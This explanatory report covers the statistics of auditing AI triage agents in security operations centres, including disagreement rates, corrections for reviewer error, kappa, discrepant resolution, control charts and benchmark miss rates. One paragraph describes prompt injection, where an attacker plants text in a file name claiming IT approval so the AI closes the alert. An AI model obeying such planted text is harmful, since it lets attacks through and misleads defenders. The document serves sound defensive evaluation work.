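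These figures can't replace a blind audit, because the analysts chose which tickets to give the AI and read its draft before deciding. They would probably have disagreed more often without the draft. Also, in all seven conflicts the AI labeled the ticket malicious and the analyst labeled it benign, whereas an audit of closed cases is meant to find those the AI labeled benign and an analyst would label malicious.

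A SOC should calculate the raw disagreement rate from the verdict alone and count differences in severity, action and justification separately. It also needs a rule for "cannot tell" verdicts. In its guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration warns against discarding unclear results. One option it gives is to calculate everything twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. If analysts re-work 475 closures, call 10 of them real threats and can't decide on another 20, the raw disagreement rate is 6.3% if the undecided cases count as threats and 2.1% if they don't.

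### How reviewers' errors enter the rate

Even with a clear definition, the raw rate depends on the analysts' accuracy as well as the AI's. Let p be the false omission rate, s the analysts' sensitivity (the share of real attacks they recognise) and f their false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases they call threats). Since the AI called every closed case harmless, a disagreement arises in one of two ways. Either the case was an attack and the analyst recognised it, or it was harmless and the analyst raised a false alarm:

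raw disagreement = p × s + (1 − p) × f

In the hypothetical week, p is 0.2%. If analysts recognise 90% of attacks and raise false alarms on 2% of harmless cases, the result is

0.002 × 0.90 + 0.998 × 0.02 = 0.0018 + 0.0200 ≈ 2.2%

Missed attacks account for only 0.18 percentage points of the 2.2% disagreement rate, or about one disagreement in twelve. In a sample of 475 cases, the analysts would disagree with the AI about ten times, and on average fewer than one of those disagreements would involve a missed attack.

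The next table changes one thing at a time:

| Situation | Raw disagreement rate | Share of disagreements that are real misses |
|---|---|---|
| The example | 2.2% | 8% |
| The AI makes no errors | 2.0% | 0% |
| The AI misses twice as many attacks | 2.4% | 15% |
| Analysts raise false alarms on 1% of harmless cases | 1.2% | 15% |
| Analysts raise false alarms on 5% of harmless cases | 5.2% | 3% |
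| A program closes every alert unread | 2.9% | 31% |

Doubling the number of missed attacks barely changes the disagreement rate, but a small change in the analysts' caution can halve or more than double it. A program that doesn't read the cases scores only slightly worse than the AI. If the analysts answered "harmless" every time without looking, the rate would be zero.

A false-alarm rate of 2% may be optimistic. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, cites operational data suggesting that experienced analysts under time pressure recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false positives. If analysts raised false alarms on 20% of closed cases, the raw disagreement rate would be about 20%, and fewer than one disagreement in a hundred would be a real miss. Most closed cases are probably easier to judge than the cases behind those figures, but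 the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial who worked without the AI's verdicts called 35% of harmless emails malicious.

### Correcting for reviewers' errors

If a SOC knows s and f, it can solve the equation for p:

p = (raw disagreement − f) ÷ (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way. In the example, (0.02176 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) gives the true rate of 0.2%.

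The formula works exactly when every input is exact. With a real sample of 475, the number of disagreements varies by chance, and the estimate varies far more:

| Disagreements in 475 | Corrected false omission rate | Missed attacks this implies in 9,500 closures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.36% | Below zero |
| 10 | 0.12% | 11 |
| 12 | 0.60% | 57 |
| 14 | 1.08% | 102 |

None of the four results would be unusual in a week with 19 missed attacks. Each extra disagreement adds about 23 attacks to the estimate, which is more than the true total. The estimate is below zero in about 41% of weeks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction for a different purpose, sets negative estimates to zero. This is a common convention, but a reader could easily mistake the zero for evidence that the AI missed nothing.

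To measure a false omission rate of 0.2% to within 0.1 percentage points this way, analysts would have to re-work about 106,000 cases. If they still recognised 90% of attacks but never raised a false alarm, they would have to re-work only about 8,500. The larger figure also assumes that the SOC knows f exactly. If f is really 2% but the SOC believes it is 1.5%, the correction gives a false omission rate of 0.76%, nearly four times the true rate.

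Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same correction for AI models that grade other models' answers. Their variance formula includes the uncertainty in the grader's own error rates. In the notation used here, with d for the raw disagreement rate, it is

[d(1 − d) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + p² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁] ÷ (s − f)²

Here n is the number of re-works. The SOC measures f on m₀ cases known to be harmless and s on m₁ known attacks. Because p is tiny, the term for s is close to zero, while the term for f keeps almost its full size. With 475 re-works, 500 known harmless cases and 50 known attacks, the standard error is about one percentage point, five times the rate the SOC wants to measure.

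The divisor, s − f, known as Youden's J, is a second source of trouble. It equals 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who labels harmless cases as threats as often as attacks, in which case the formula divides by zero. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) explains that the variance grows with 1 ÷ J², and cites earlier work showing that the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one. When one AI model graded another's answers to biology questions, Fiedler measured a J of only 0.09, with an interval that included zero. For analysts with 90% sensitivity and 2% false alarms, J is 0.88, so dividing by it does little harm. Their problem is the subtraction in the numerator, where both numbers are close to 2%.

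The error rates must also come from the same kind of cases as the audit. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on refrigerator compressors that an automatic system had passed as sound. A human reviewer listened to recordings of 195 of them and judged 13.3% faulty. The researchers then tested the reviewer on 50 other recordings, half of them from compressors with planted faults. When undecided answers are excluded, the reviewer recognised 19 of 21 faulty compressors but also judged 11 of 19 sound ones faulty.

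With a false-alarm rate of 11 in 19, or 58%, the corrected fault rate would be negative. But Feng and colleagues had picked unusually difficult recordings for the test, so they assumed that the reviewer's false-alarm rate on ordinary units was between 5% and 10%, which gives a corrected fault rate of 4–10%. The reviewer's false alarms probably explain much of the original 13.3%, but the corrected range depends on that assumption. A SOC would have the same problem if it measured its analysts' false-alarm rate on difficult phishing emails and applied the result to routine sign-ins.

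Adjudicating the disagreements is usually better than correcting for them. In the example, adjudication means investigating about ten more cases, which takes less than four hours at 20 minutes each. If adjudicators reject every false alarm and confirm every real find, the confirmed error rate is p × s, or 0.18% on average. Dividing that by s gives 0.2%, with a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points instead of 0.76.

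The adjudicators have to be very good at rejecting false alarms, though. The 475 re-works produce about 9.5 false alarms and 0.86 real finds. If adjudicators upheld one false alarm in ten, they would more than double the confirmed error rate. They should look for evidence that settles the question, as the adjudicator did by asking whether the accountant had created the rule.

### Why Cohen's kappa is useless here

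Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently look for defects in 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, and they agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%. Had they flagged conversations at random at those rates, they would have agreed on

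(15 ÷ 80) × (9 ÷ 80) + (65 ÷ 80) × (71 ÷ 80) = 0.742

so kappa is (0.900 − 0.742) ÷ (1 − 0.742), or 0.61.

Now take an audit that contains only closed cases. Let h be the share that the analyst also calls harmless. The AI called all of them harmless, so the observed agreement is h. To get the chance agreement, one multiplies the two reviewers' shares for each verdict and adds the results. The AI's share is 1 for "harmless" and 0 for "threat", which gives

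1 × h + 0 × (1 − h) = h

Observed and chance agreement both equal h, the share of cases in which the analyst agrees with the AI, so kappa is (h − h) ÷ (1 − h), which is zero. If the analyst never disagrees, h is 1 and kappa is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Kappa would be zero whether the analyst disagreed on one of 475 cases or on 400 of them.

Adding escalated cases makes it possible to calculate kappa, but overall agreement is still not a good measure because it depends on the mix of cases sampled. If escalation counts as a verdict of "threat" and analysts make errors at the rates in the example, they would agree with the AI on about 94% of the whole week's cases. In a sample of 475 closed and 500 escalated cases, the same analysts would agree with the same AI on only 56%, because escalated cases make up a larger share of the sample and most of them are harmless.

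The FDA discourages relying on kappa or overall agreement alone and recommends publishing the full table of counts and separate agreement rates with confidence intervals. For closed cases, a SOC can report how many cases analysts re-worked, how many they called threats, how many they couldn't decide, and how many errors adjudication confirmed. Reporting one confirmed miss in 475 cases, with a Wilson interval of 0.04% to 1.18%, is more informative than reporting kappa.

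### Why the miss rate needs escalated cases too

The miss rate depends on how many attacks the AI caught as well as how many it missed. In the hypothetical week, the AI escalated 500 cases, of which 81 were attacks and 419 were harmless, but the SOC knows this split only if its analysts judged all 500 correctly.

Suppose they recognised 90% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 20% of the harmless cases, which is within the range in *SIR-Bench*. They would record about 157 attacks. With 19 missed attacks among the closures, the miss rate would seem to be 19 ÷ (19 + 157), or 11%, instead of 19%. The real distortion is probably smaller, because many false alarms are discovered during the response, for example when an employee confirms a login, but the SOC would have to check to know.

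It should therefore re-work and adjudicate a random sample of escalated cases, as it does the closed ones. If a sample of 100 from the 500 escalated cases contains 16 confirmed attacks, the estimate for all 500 is 80, with a range of about 50 to 122. If analysts already handle escalated cases in the same queue as the audit cases and without seeing the AI's verdict, their first verdicts can serve as the blind re-work, and only adjudication remains.

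### The mistakes that adjudication never sees

An adjudicator may find that the human reviewer was wrong, as the second reviewers did for 18 of the 84 disputed responses in *AI Security Leaderboard*. In 16 of those 18, the first expert had decided that the chatbot gave in to a harmful request, so the software appeared to have missed it.

The reversals lowered the software's apparent miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. The effect was most extreme for responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The experts had first labelled five of these responses harmful, and the software had missed all five, a miss rate of 100%. On the second pass, reviewers judged none of the five harmful.

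But nobody re-examined the other 516 of the 600 responses, on which the expert and the software had agreed. The second pass could therefore only lower the software's error count. If the expert and the software had both been wrong on 2% of those responses, the software would have had about ten more errors.

Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA illustrates the bias with made-up results for 220 people who take a new test and an older, imperfect one. The 175 people whom the new test calls negative correspond to an AI's closed cases:

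| Older test's result | People | People who have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (a disagreement) | 4 | 1 |
| Negative (an agreement) | 171 | 6 |
| Total | 175 | 7 |

Checking only the four disagreements finds one error, which gives an error rate of 0.6%. The true rate is 4% (7 in 175). Across all 220 people, changing the older test's results to match the adjudicator's would raise agreement between the tests from 95.9% to 99.5%. This procedure can only raise agreement, and the FDA points out that it would do so even if the adjudicator tossed a coin.

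The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the disagreements. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* also finds that experts typically advise against this. A SOC can still use adjudication to find and fix missed attacks, but it should leave the raw counts unchanged and publish the adjudicated counts beside them. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* is a good model. Its researchers ran a third test on 86 conflicting results but reclassified none of them. The third test matched the new system on 55 results and the older one on 31.

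How much the bias matters in a SOC depends on how often the analyst and the AI miss the same attacks. If the analyst recognises 90% of the attacks that the AI closed, the confirmed error rate is 10% below the true rate. If both tend to miss difficult attacks and the analyst recognises only half, the confirmed rate is half the true rate. Both would also miss an attack that left no trace in the logs the SOC collects. For example, if the accountant's company had not kept mailbox logs, blind re-work could not have found the forwarding rule.

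Experiments with several AI systems show that shared misses are common, at least among machines. In the replayed attack that Tsegai and colleagues used, all five simpler agent designs missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. Two of the 26 were identical to log lines from harmless activity, apart from the time and process number. But only 32 alerts were caught by all five designs, so most of the attack alerts that one design missed were caught by at least one other. All five ran on the same model, and a human analyst is presumably more independent of the AI than the designs were of each other.

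In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often two simpler machine-learning models made errors on the same cases when rating the severity of network traffic. Each was wrong about 19–20% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%. In the system that combined them, 90.6% of the dangerous underestimates occurred where the two models agreed. This is partly because the system took the more severe rating whenever they disagreed, which removed most of the other underestimates. The models also shared their training data and input features, which an analyst and an AI don't.

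### Re-working some of the agreed cases

The remedy is to give second analysts a random selection of the agreed cases along with the disputed ones, with both verdicts hidden. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) follows this design to compare two AI judges. A human who did not see the original labels adjudicated every apparent error by either judge in a chosen subset, plus a control sample on which both judges appeared to be right.

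In the weekly audit of 475 closures, the coordinator could send out all ten or so disputed cases and 40 of the 465 agreed ones. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 17 hours. Each agreed case in this second sample represents about 12 in the first, so the coordinator has to count any new error found in one as about 12 errors, using the same weighting as for strata.

A second re-work of this size would reveal a serious shared weakness but not a rare one. Over 13 weeks, second analysts would re-work 520 agreed cases. If they found no attacks, up to 0.6% of the agreed cases could still be attacks, which is three times the total false omission rate in the example. At the example's rates, the quarter's 6,000 agreed cases would contain only about one shared miss, and it would probably not be among the 520 re-worked.

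Planting known attacks in the audit queue is a much faster way to measure the analysts' sensitivity. If analysts recognise 54 of 60 planted attacks, their sensitivity is 90%, with an interval of about 80% to 95%. The SOC can then divide the confirmed error rate by 0.9 to allow for the attacks they overlook. The planted attacks need to be as difficult to recognise as the ones the AI closes, or the test will overestimate the analysts' sensitivity. Real attacks that the AI missed in the past are a good source, once the coordinator has changed any details that analysts might remember. Feng and colleagues recommend a similar test for factory inspectors when they start work and every three months afterwards, using about 20 faulty and 20 normal recordings.

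The second re-work also measures how often two people disagree about the same case. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a second expert labelled 120 of the 600 responses, and kappa between the experts was 0.80. Kappa is meaningful there because both experts used both labels. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, seven of the eight disagreements between the two reviewers were real defects that one of them had missed. Most disagreements in the SOC example are false alarms, because only one closure in 500 is an attack, whereas almost one conversation in five in the study had a defect.

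Measuring how often analysts disagree with each other also guards against a misleading comparison. Suppose two analysts each recognise 90% of attacks and raise false alarms on 2% of harmless cases, independently of each other. They would disagree with each other on about 4% of closed cases, because either can raise a false alarm. Each would disagree with the AI on only 2.2%, because the AI called all of those cases harmless. A provider could truthfully say that its AI agrees with analysts more often than they agree with each other, but the same would be true of a program that closed every alert without reading it.

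## Why does the disagreement rate change during a deployment?

A disagreement rate can change because the AI, the cases, the analysts or the rules for closing cases have changed. If samples are small, it can also rise and fall by chance even when none of these has changed. No security provider or research paper appears to have publicly reported blind disagreement rates over successive weeks or months, so public data can't show which of these causes matters most. Some companies probably have the data. Tevet describes a validation process that Intezer repeats every week, which would produce such a series. CrowdStrike warns that an agent's accuracy "will inevitably drift" without continuous evaluation, but gives no figures over time.

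### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

The nearest published equivalent is a before-and-after comparison from Elastic in August 2026. Its security team compared the verdict its AI agents gave on each case with the reason the analyst chose when closing it. The two matched about 60% of the time at first, and 92% after the team gave the agents more context without switching models. This included the investigation guide for each detection rule, personnel data showing who had just joined the company or was about to leave, and analysts' closing reasons from the previous 30 days of cases on the same rule.

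The extra context probably made the agents more accurate. But the analysts could see the AI's output throughout, and they changed how they used it. When the AI was often wrong, they stopped reading its summaries. Later they checked the summary and closed the case straight away. Elastic gave them a button for this, labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which also fills in the closing notes. So the 60% comes from analysts who largely ignored the AI, and the 92% from analysts who started with its answer.

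Greater deference would also raise agreement, as the experiments with visible verdicts suggest. If analysts accept every correct verdict and some of the wrong ones, very different agents could all produce Elastic's second figure:

| AI verdicts that are correct | Wrong verdicts that analysts accept | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0% | 92% |
| 84% | 50% | 92% |
| 60% | 80% | 92% |

The last row, in which the AI has not improved at all, is unlikely, but the agreement rate can't rule it out.

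Analysts may also accept more of an AI's work because it has become easier to check. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports much higher adoption after its researchers changed the AI's output to make the evidence easier to verify. One revision changed only the layout of the AI's reports, not its reasoning or tools.

Elastic's agents also learn from the analysts. They are instructed to treat an analyst's closing reason as the truth. If analysts closed 48 of the last 50 alerts from a rule as false positives, that is good evidence that the next alert is also a false positive, but the agent will also learn from any mistakes among the 48. Agreement then rises partly because the AI and the analysts make the same errors.

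To isolate accuracy, Elastic could run the old and new agents on the same saved cases and compare both sets of verdicts with those of analysts who had seen neither. The new agents' lookups would have to exclude the saved cases, because otherwise the agents could read the answers.

### A fall from 14 disagreements to 8

Even in a properly blind audit, the disagreement rate can fall without any improvement in the AI. Suppose analysts re-work 475 closed cases in one week and disagree with the AI on 14, then re-work another 475 a month later and disagree on 8. The rate has fallen from 2.9% to 1.7%, a drop of more than 40%.

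If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each of the 22 disagreements would have been equally likely to fall in either week, like the toss of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would then happen about 29% of the time. The 95% interval for the change between the two weeks runs roughly from a fall of 3.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.6.

The SOC would need about 2,100 re-works in each period, or four and a half weeks at 475 a week, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the disagreement rate from 3% to 1.7%. If it found 56 disagreements in one four-week period and 32 in the next, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time.

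### Control charts

Comparing two weeks that somebody picked afterwards is especially misleading, because there is nearly always a high week and a low week to choose from. A control chart avoids this by plotting every week against limits set in advance. The centre line is the average rate over a stable baseline period, and the usual limits are three standard errors on either side:

p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄) ÷ n)

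Here p̄ is the baseline rate and n is the week's sample size. With a baseline of 2.2% and 475 re-works, the limits are 0.2% and 4.2%. Anything from 1 to 20 disagreements is therefore within the normal range, including 14 and 8. If the rate stays at 2.2%, a week will exceed the upper limit about once in eight years. The limits depend on the sample size, so a SOC that changes its sampling rate has to recalculate them. With 125 re-works, the upper limit would be 6.1%.

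A result outside the limits is a signal for the coordinator to look for a cause. On many charts, a long run of results on one side of the centre line is also a signal. Eight weeks in a row on the same side would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of eight-week periods, so this rule can reveal a small, lasting change even when no result crosses a limit.

The coordinator should keep the baseline fixed until there is a known reason to replace it. If the coordinator recalculates the centre line every week from recent results, a slow decline becomes part of the baseline.

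However, a chart of raw disagreements is almost useless for noticing missed attacks, because most disagreements are analysts' false alarms. If the number of missed attacks in the hypothetical SOC doubled, the chart would take about three years on average to cross its upper limit. A separate chart of confirmed misses would show the increase much sooner. Before the increase, analysts who recognise 90% of attacks would find an average of 0.86 misses a week, so the upper limit falls between three and four. After the same doubling, a week with four or more confirmed misses would occur after about 11 weeks on average. This chart would also give a false signal about once every 20 months.

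### The lag in a rolling average

Dropzone AI tracks its agent's results with rolling averages over several time frames. A rolling average covers the most recent weeks, and each new week replaces the oldest. Dropzone says this keeps a sudden spike in errors from skewing its long-term assessment and helps it tell a temporary shift from a lasting one. It doesn't say how long the time frames are.

The same smoothing delays bad news. Suppose a model update doubles the disagreement rate from 2% to 4% overnight. Leaving out chance variation, the averages would be:

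| Weeks since the update | Latest week | 4-week average | 13-week average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 4% | 4% | 2.6% |
| 8 | 4% | 4% | 3.2% |
| 13 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Two months after a single jump in the disagreement rate, a manager who looked only at the 13-week average would see a gradual rise that still seemed to be under way, even though the rate had not changed since the jump. The longer window is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points at a true rate of 2%, compared with 0.64 for a single week. Dropzone uses several windows, which is a sensible compromise, and also looks for immediate shifts after each update, when a long average is least useful.

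A 13-week rolling average can fall without any improvement in the latest week when a bad week from three months ago drops out. Consecutive averages share 12 weeks of data, so a smooth downward line is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks.

### When the mix of cases changes

Once a change is too large to be chance, the coordinator should check whether the AI is still closing the same kinds of cases. In the following example, a hypothetical SOC closes only phishing cases and cloud alerts:

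| | Share of cases, first month | Disagreement, first month | Share of cases, later month | Disagreement, later month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 50% | 1% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Cloud alerts | 50% | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | 3% | 100% | 1.7% |

Disagreement rose for both types, but the total fell by almost half because the SOC now closes far more phishing cases, on which the AI and the analysts rarely disagree. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. The totals are weighted averages:

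First month: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%

Later month: 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.68%

To remove the effect of the mix, the coordinator applies the first month's shares to the later month's rates:

0.5 × 1.2% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.6%

On the same mix of cases, disagreement rose from 3% to 3.6%. The unadjusted 1.7% is still the right figure for estimating how many of the later month's closures an analyst would dispute, but not for judging whether the AI has improved.

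Dropzone uses weighted averages for this purpose, to "normalize performance tracking" across categories such as phishing, endpoint and cloud. It says this prevents any single category from dominating the analysis, which could mean that it keeps the mix fixed or weights every category equally. The two methods give the same result here only because the first month was split evenly. If phishing had been 90% of cases from the start, equal weights would have made cloud alerts count for five times their actual share.

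Reweighting makes the estimate less precise when a type has become rare. Of 475 closures drawn at random in the later month, only about 48 would be cloud alerts, with about three disagreements, and those three determine most of the adjusted rate. The standard error of the adjusted rate is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the unadjusted rate. If the coordinator instead draws half the sample from each type, that falls to about 0.85 points. Even then, a rise from 3% to 3.6% in a single sample could easily be due to chance, so the SOC would need many more re-works to establish that the AI had got worse.

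The mix of alert types can change within months. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that SOC alerts related to companies' own use of AI rose by 685% from February to June 2026, and that 94.1% of these alerts were noise. If AI-related alerts had made up 1% of a SOC's alerts in February and all other alerts had stayed level, they would have made up about 7% in June. An alert type that didn't exist in the first month has no weight in the adjusted rate, so the coordinator has to report it separately until there is a new baseline.

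Similar changes can happen within a single alert type. CrowdStrike suggests that a SOC with reliable AI triage can make its detection software more sensitive, since the AI will handle the extra false alarms. Suppose the hypothetical SOC does this and gets another 9,500 harmless alerts a week, all easy to close. The AI would still miss the same 19 attacks, but they would now be among 19,000 closures, so the false omission rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. Reweighting by alert type wouldn't correct for this if the new alerts had the same labels as the old ones, so the SOC would have to notice that the number of alerts had doubled.

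### Why the rate falls

The coordinator can tell many of the remaining causes apart by testing the current AI on a set of saved cases after every change. Each case includes its original logs and a verdict that adjudicators have settled, and the set needs plenty of known attacks. The engineers shouldn't see these cases, or they may tune the AI to them. Each test needs more than one run, because the same agent can give different verdicts on the same evidence. In *SIR-Bench*, standard deviations across ten runs ranged from 1 to 3 percentage points.

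**A better agent** misses fewer attacks in the saved cases without escalating more cases. It should also run fewer searches that return nothing. When Tsegai and colleagues tested their three-agent design, 10 of its 225 attack investigations included an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for the simpler designs. If a SOC sees fewer missed attacks and fewer empty searches, a better agent is a plausible explanation for the improvement.

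**Corrected instructions** should lower disagreement only in the cases they concern, starting on the day of the correction. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes an agent that audits waybills, the documents that accompany shipments. A person developed the agent's rules daily over 22 days while human auditors still reviewed every case. An operator who keeps a dated record of each rule can re-run the versions from before and after it on the same cases.

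Correcting an instruction may also settle a difference of definition. If the AI starts calling blocked attacks "benign", as the analysts do, the raw disagreement rate falls but the AI is no better at finding attacks. The confirmed error rate would not change if adjudicators had already been treating such cases as differences of definition. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for checking the quality of online content, sorts the misses from its audits by cause, including badly calibrated scores, failures of perception and ambiguous policy. If only the misses caused by ambiguous policy fell, that would mean the rules had become clearer, not that the system could recognise more.

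**Easier cases** lower the overall disagreement rate, while the rate within each type of case stays about the same. If the old version of the AI is still available, the coordinator can run it on the new cases. If the old version's error rate has fallen too, the cases have become easier.

**More escalation** also removes difficult cases from those the AI closes. Suppose the AI in the hypothetical week becomes more cautious and escalates 1,000 cases instead of 500, and the extra 500 include 10 of the 19 attacks it used to close. The false omission rate drops from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the miss rate from 19% to 9%. Customers are safer, but analysts have twice as many escalated cases, which adds 167 hours of work a week. Tsegai and colleagues therefore advise reading the miss rate together with the share of alerts sent to analysts. A provider that reported only the lower disagreement rate would present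 its analysts' extra work as an improvement in its AI.

Where closure depends on a confidence threshold, as in Elastic's software, the operator can produce this effect by changing a single setting. Musquez, the engineer who wrote Elastic's account, has also written about the company's decision to let AI close 12% of cases on its own, with a breakdown of accuracy at every confidence level. The coordinator can use that breakdown to check whether disagreement has changed over time among closures with the same confidence.

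The hardest cause to detect is **reviewers coming to think like the AI**. Blinding hides the AI's verdict on the case under review, but an analyst who has spent months reading the AI's reports on other cases may have picked up its habits, such as treating a clean internet address as reassuring. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts became more comfortable trusting the AI's output the more they shaped its behaviour. The study didn't test whether they also judged cases differently without the AI, so this effect is only a possibility.

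A drop in analysts' suspicion could easily look like an improvement in the AI. Suppose analysts start raising false alarms on 1% of harmless cases instead of 2%, but recognise only 50% of attacks instead of 90%. With the AI unchanged, the raw disagreement rate falls from 2.2% to 1.1% and the confirmed error rate from 0.18% to 0.10%, so the AI appears about twice as good on both measures.

If the regular reviewers had started making some of the AI's mistakes themselves, they would recognise fewer planted attacks than before. The coordinator can also give some of the audit cases to analysts who don't work with the AI. If these analysts disagree with the AI much more often than the regular reviewers do, and adjudication supports them, the regular reviewers have probably started making some of its mistakes.

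### Why the rate rises

A rising rate can come from a worse AI, more difficult work or a better audit. The saved cases, the escalation rate and the planted attacks help to distinguish these too:

| Cause | What else the SOC would observe |
|---|---|
| A new attack method | The confirmed misses share a technique, while results on the saved cases stay the same |
| A worse model or prompt | The rise begins on the day of the update, and the AI also does worse on the saved cases |
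| A broken log connection | More live searches return no records, while results on the saved cases stay the same |
| More attacks of the usual kinds | The escalated cases also contain more attacks, and the miss rate is steady |
| A lower threshold for closing cases | The AI escalates less, and the extra disagreements are on closures that the old threshold would have prevented |
| More difficult types of case | The rate within each type is steady |
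| More suspicious analysts | They raise more false alarms on saved harmless cases, and confirmed errors barely change |
| More skilled analysts | They recognise more planted attacks, and confirmed errors rise although the AI hasn't changed |

An AI can miss a larger share of attacks without getting worse at any one kind. In *SIR-Bench*, the agent missed 0.7% of real attacks in the password-guessing category but 6.0% in the misconfigured-systems category. If a SOC's attacks shifted from the first category to the second, the same agent would miss a much larger share of them.

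Attackers may also change their methods because of the AI. CrowdStrike warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the AI mistakes for an instruction. For example, an attacker might write in a file name that the IT department has approved the activity. The audit can catch this if the analyst who re-works the case recognises the planted text. But saved cases from before the attack began would not reveal the problem, so the coordinator should add confirmed examples to the saved set as they appear.

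An update can lower accuracy even when it adds a capable model. The waybill system in *Trace2Policy* ran on about nine layers of written rules, with a fallback language model switched off. When the researchers turned it on, using Claude Opus 4.6 for 13–20% of cases, accuracy fell on all three test sets. Each comparison used the same cases with and without the model, so a change in the mix of cases can't explain the drop.

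The disagreement rate often has several possible causes at once. If a SOC updates its model, lowers the closing threshold and takes on a new customer in the same week, it can't separate their effects using the weekly rate alone. If the old version of the model is still available, the SOC can randomly assign new cases to the old or new version for a few weeks, and have the same analysts re-work closures from both without knowing which version made them. Both versions then get the same mix of cases, attackers and reviewers. The coordinator still has to compare how much each version escalates, because a more cautious version will escalate more of the hard cases and close easier ones.

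## How far can figures from live operations be trusted?

An audit of live work covers customers' actual cases in their actual proportions. But nobody knows the right answers in advance, no comparison group shows what people would have done with the same cases, and engineers keep changing the AI during the audit. In a controlled test, researchers know which cases are attacks and can run several systems on the same cases, but the mix of cases is artificial.

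Most published evidence comes from tests. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) graded 87 core studies by type of evidence. Only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs, and the rest relied on public benchmarks, simulations or limited data.

### Two tests with known answers

*SIR-Bench*, published in April 2026, reports a test that Amazon Web Services (AWS) researchers ran on their own agent. They took 129 incident patterns from internal security records, built cloud environments like the original ones, and ran the attacks again from a machine in a separate account. For the harmless cases, they used activity that looks like an attack, such as legitimate administrative work. A language model then wrote variations on each pattern, and security engineers rejected about 15% of the variations because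 they were unrealistic or had too little evidence.

This produced 794 cases, 475 of them attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, treating the other 85 as attacks.

The October 2026 study by Tsegai and colleagues compared six designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. Each design received one alert at a time and had to search the logs for the rest of the evidence. Among the five simpler designs, the most basic had the lowest miss rate, 40.4%. It made at most three searches and answered in one pass. A design that ran three investigations and took a majority vote missed 54.2%, and one that used questions to check its own work missed 70.2%. AIDA, the sixth design, missed 3.1% but sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the others.

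A controlled test also lets researchers change one part of a system at a time. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, AIDA caught 50 with either GPT-4.1 or the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, but only 5 with Llama 3.1 8B. The 3.1% miss rate therefore applies to a particular design running on a particular model.

AI has performed much worse in other tests. In a simulation described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of false alarms, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that had set off an alert had no open alert left.

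### From a test score to a live error rate

The AWS agent closed 248 cases in its test, 14 of which were attacks, for a false omission rate of 5.6%. AIDA closed 1,017 alerts, including 7 from the attack, for a rate of 0.7%. Neither figure predicts the rate in a live SOC, because attacks made up 60% of the cases in the first test and 18% in the second.

Let a be the share of attacks among all cases, m the miss rate and r the share of harmless cases that the AI closes. Then

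false omission rate = m × a ÷ (m × a + r × (1 − a))

For the AWS agent, m is 2.9% and r is 73.4%. For AIDA, m is 3.1% and r is 98.8%. If those stay fixed and attacks become rarer, the false omission rate falls steeply:

| Share of attacks | AWS agent | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| As tested (60% and 18%) | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.44% | 0.35% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.0003% |

The AWS agent's rate falls by a factor of about 140 between the first row and the third, although the agent is the same. Tsegai and colleagues' second test shows the same effect in real results. The test used 337 alerts from a different staged attack, of which only 20 were attack alerts. AIDA missed one of the 20 (5%), a higher miss rate than before, yet its false omission rate was 0.3%, less than half the earlier figure.

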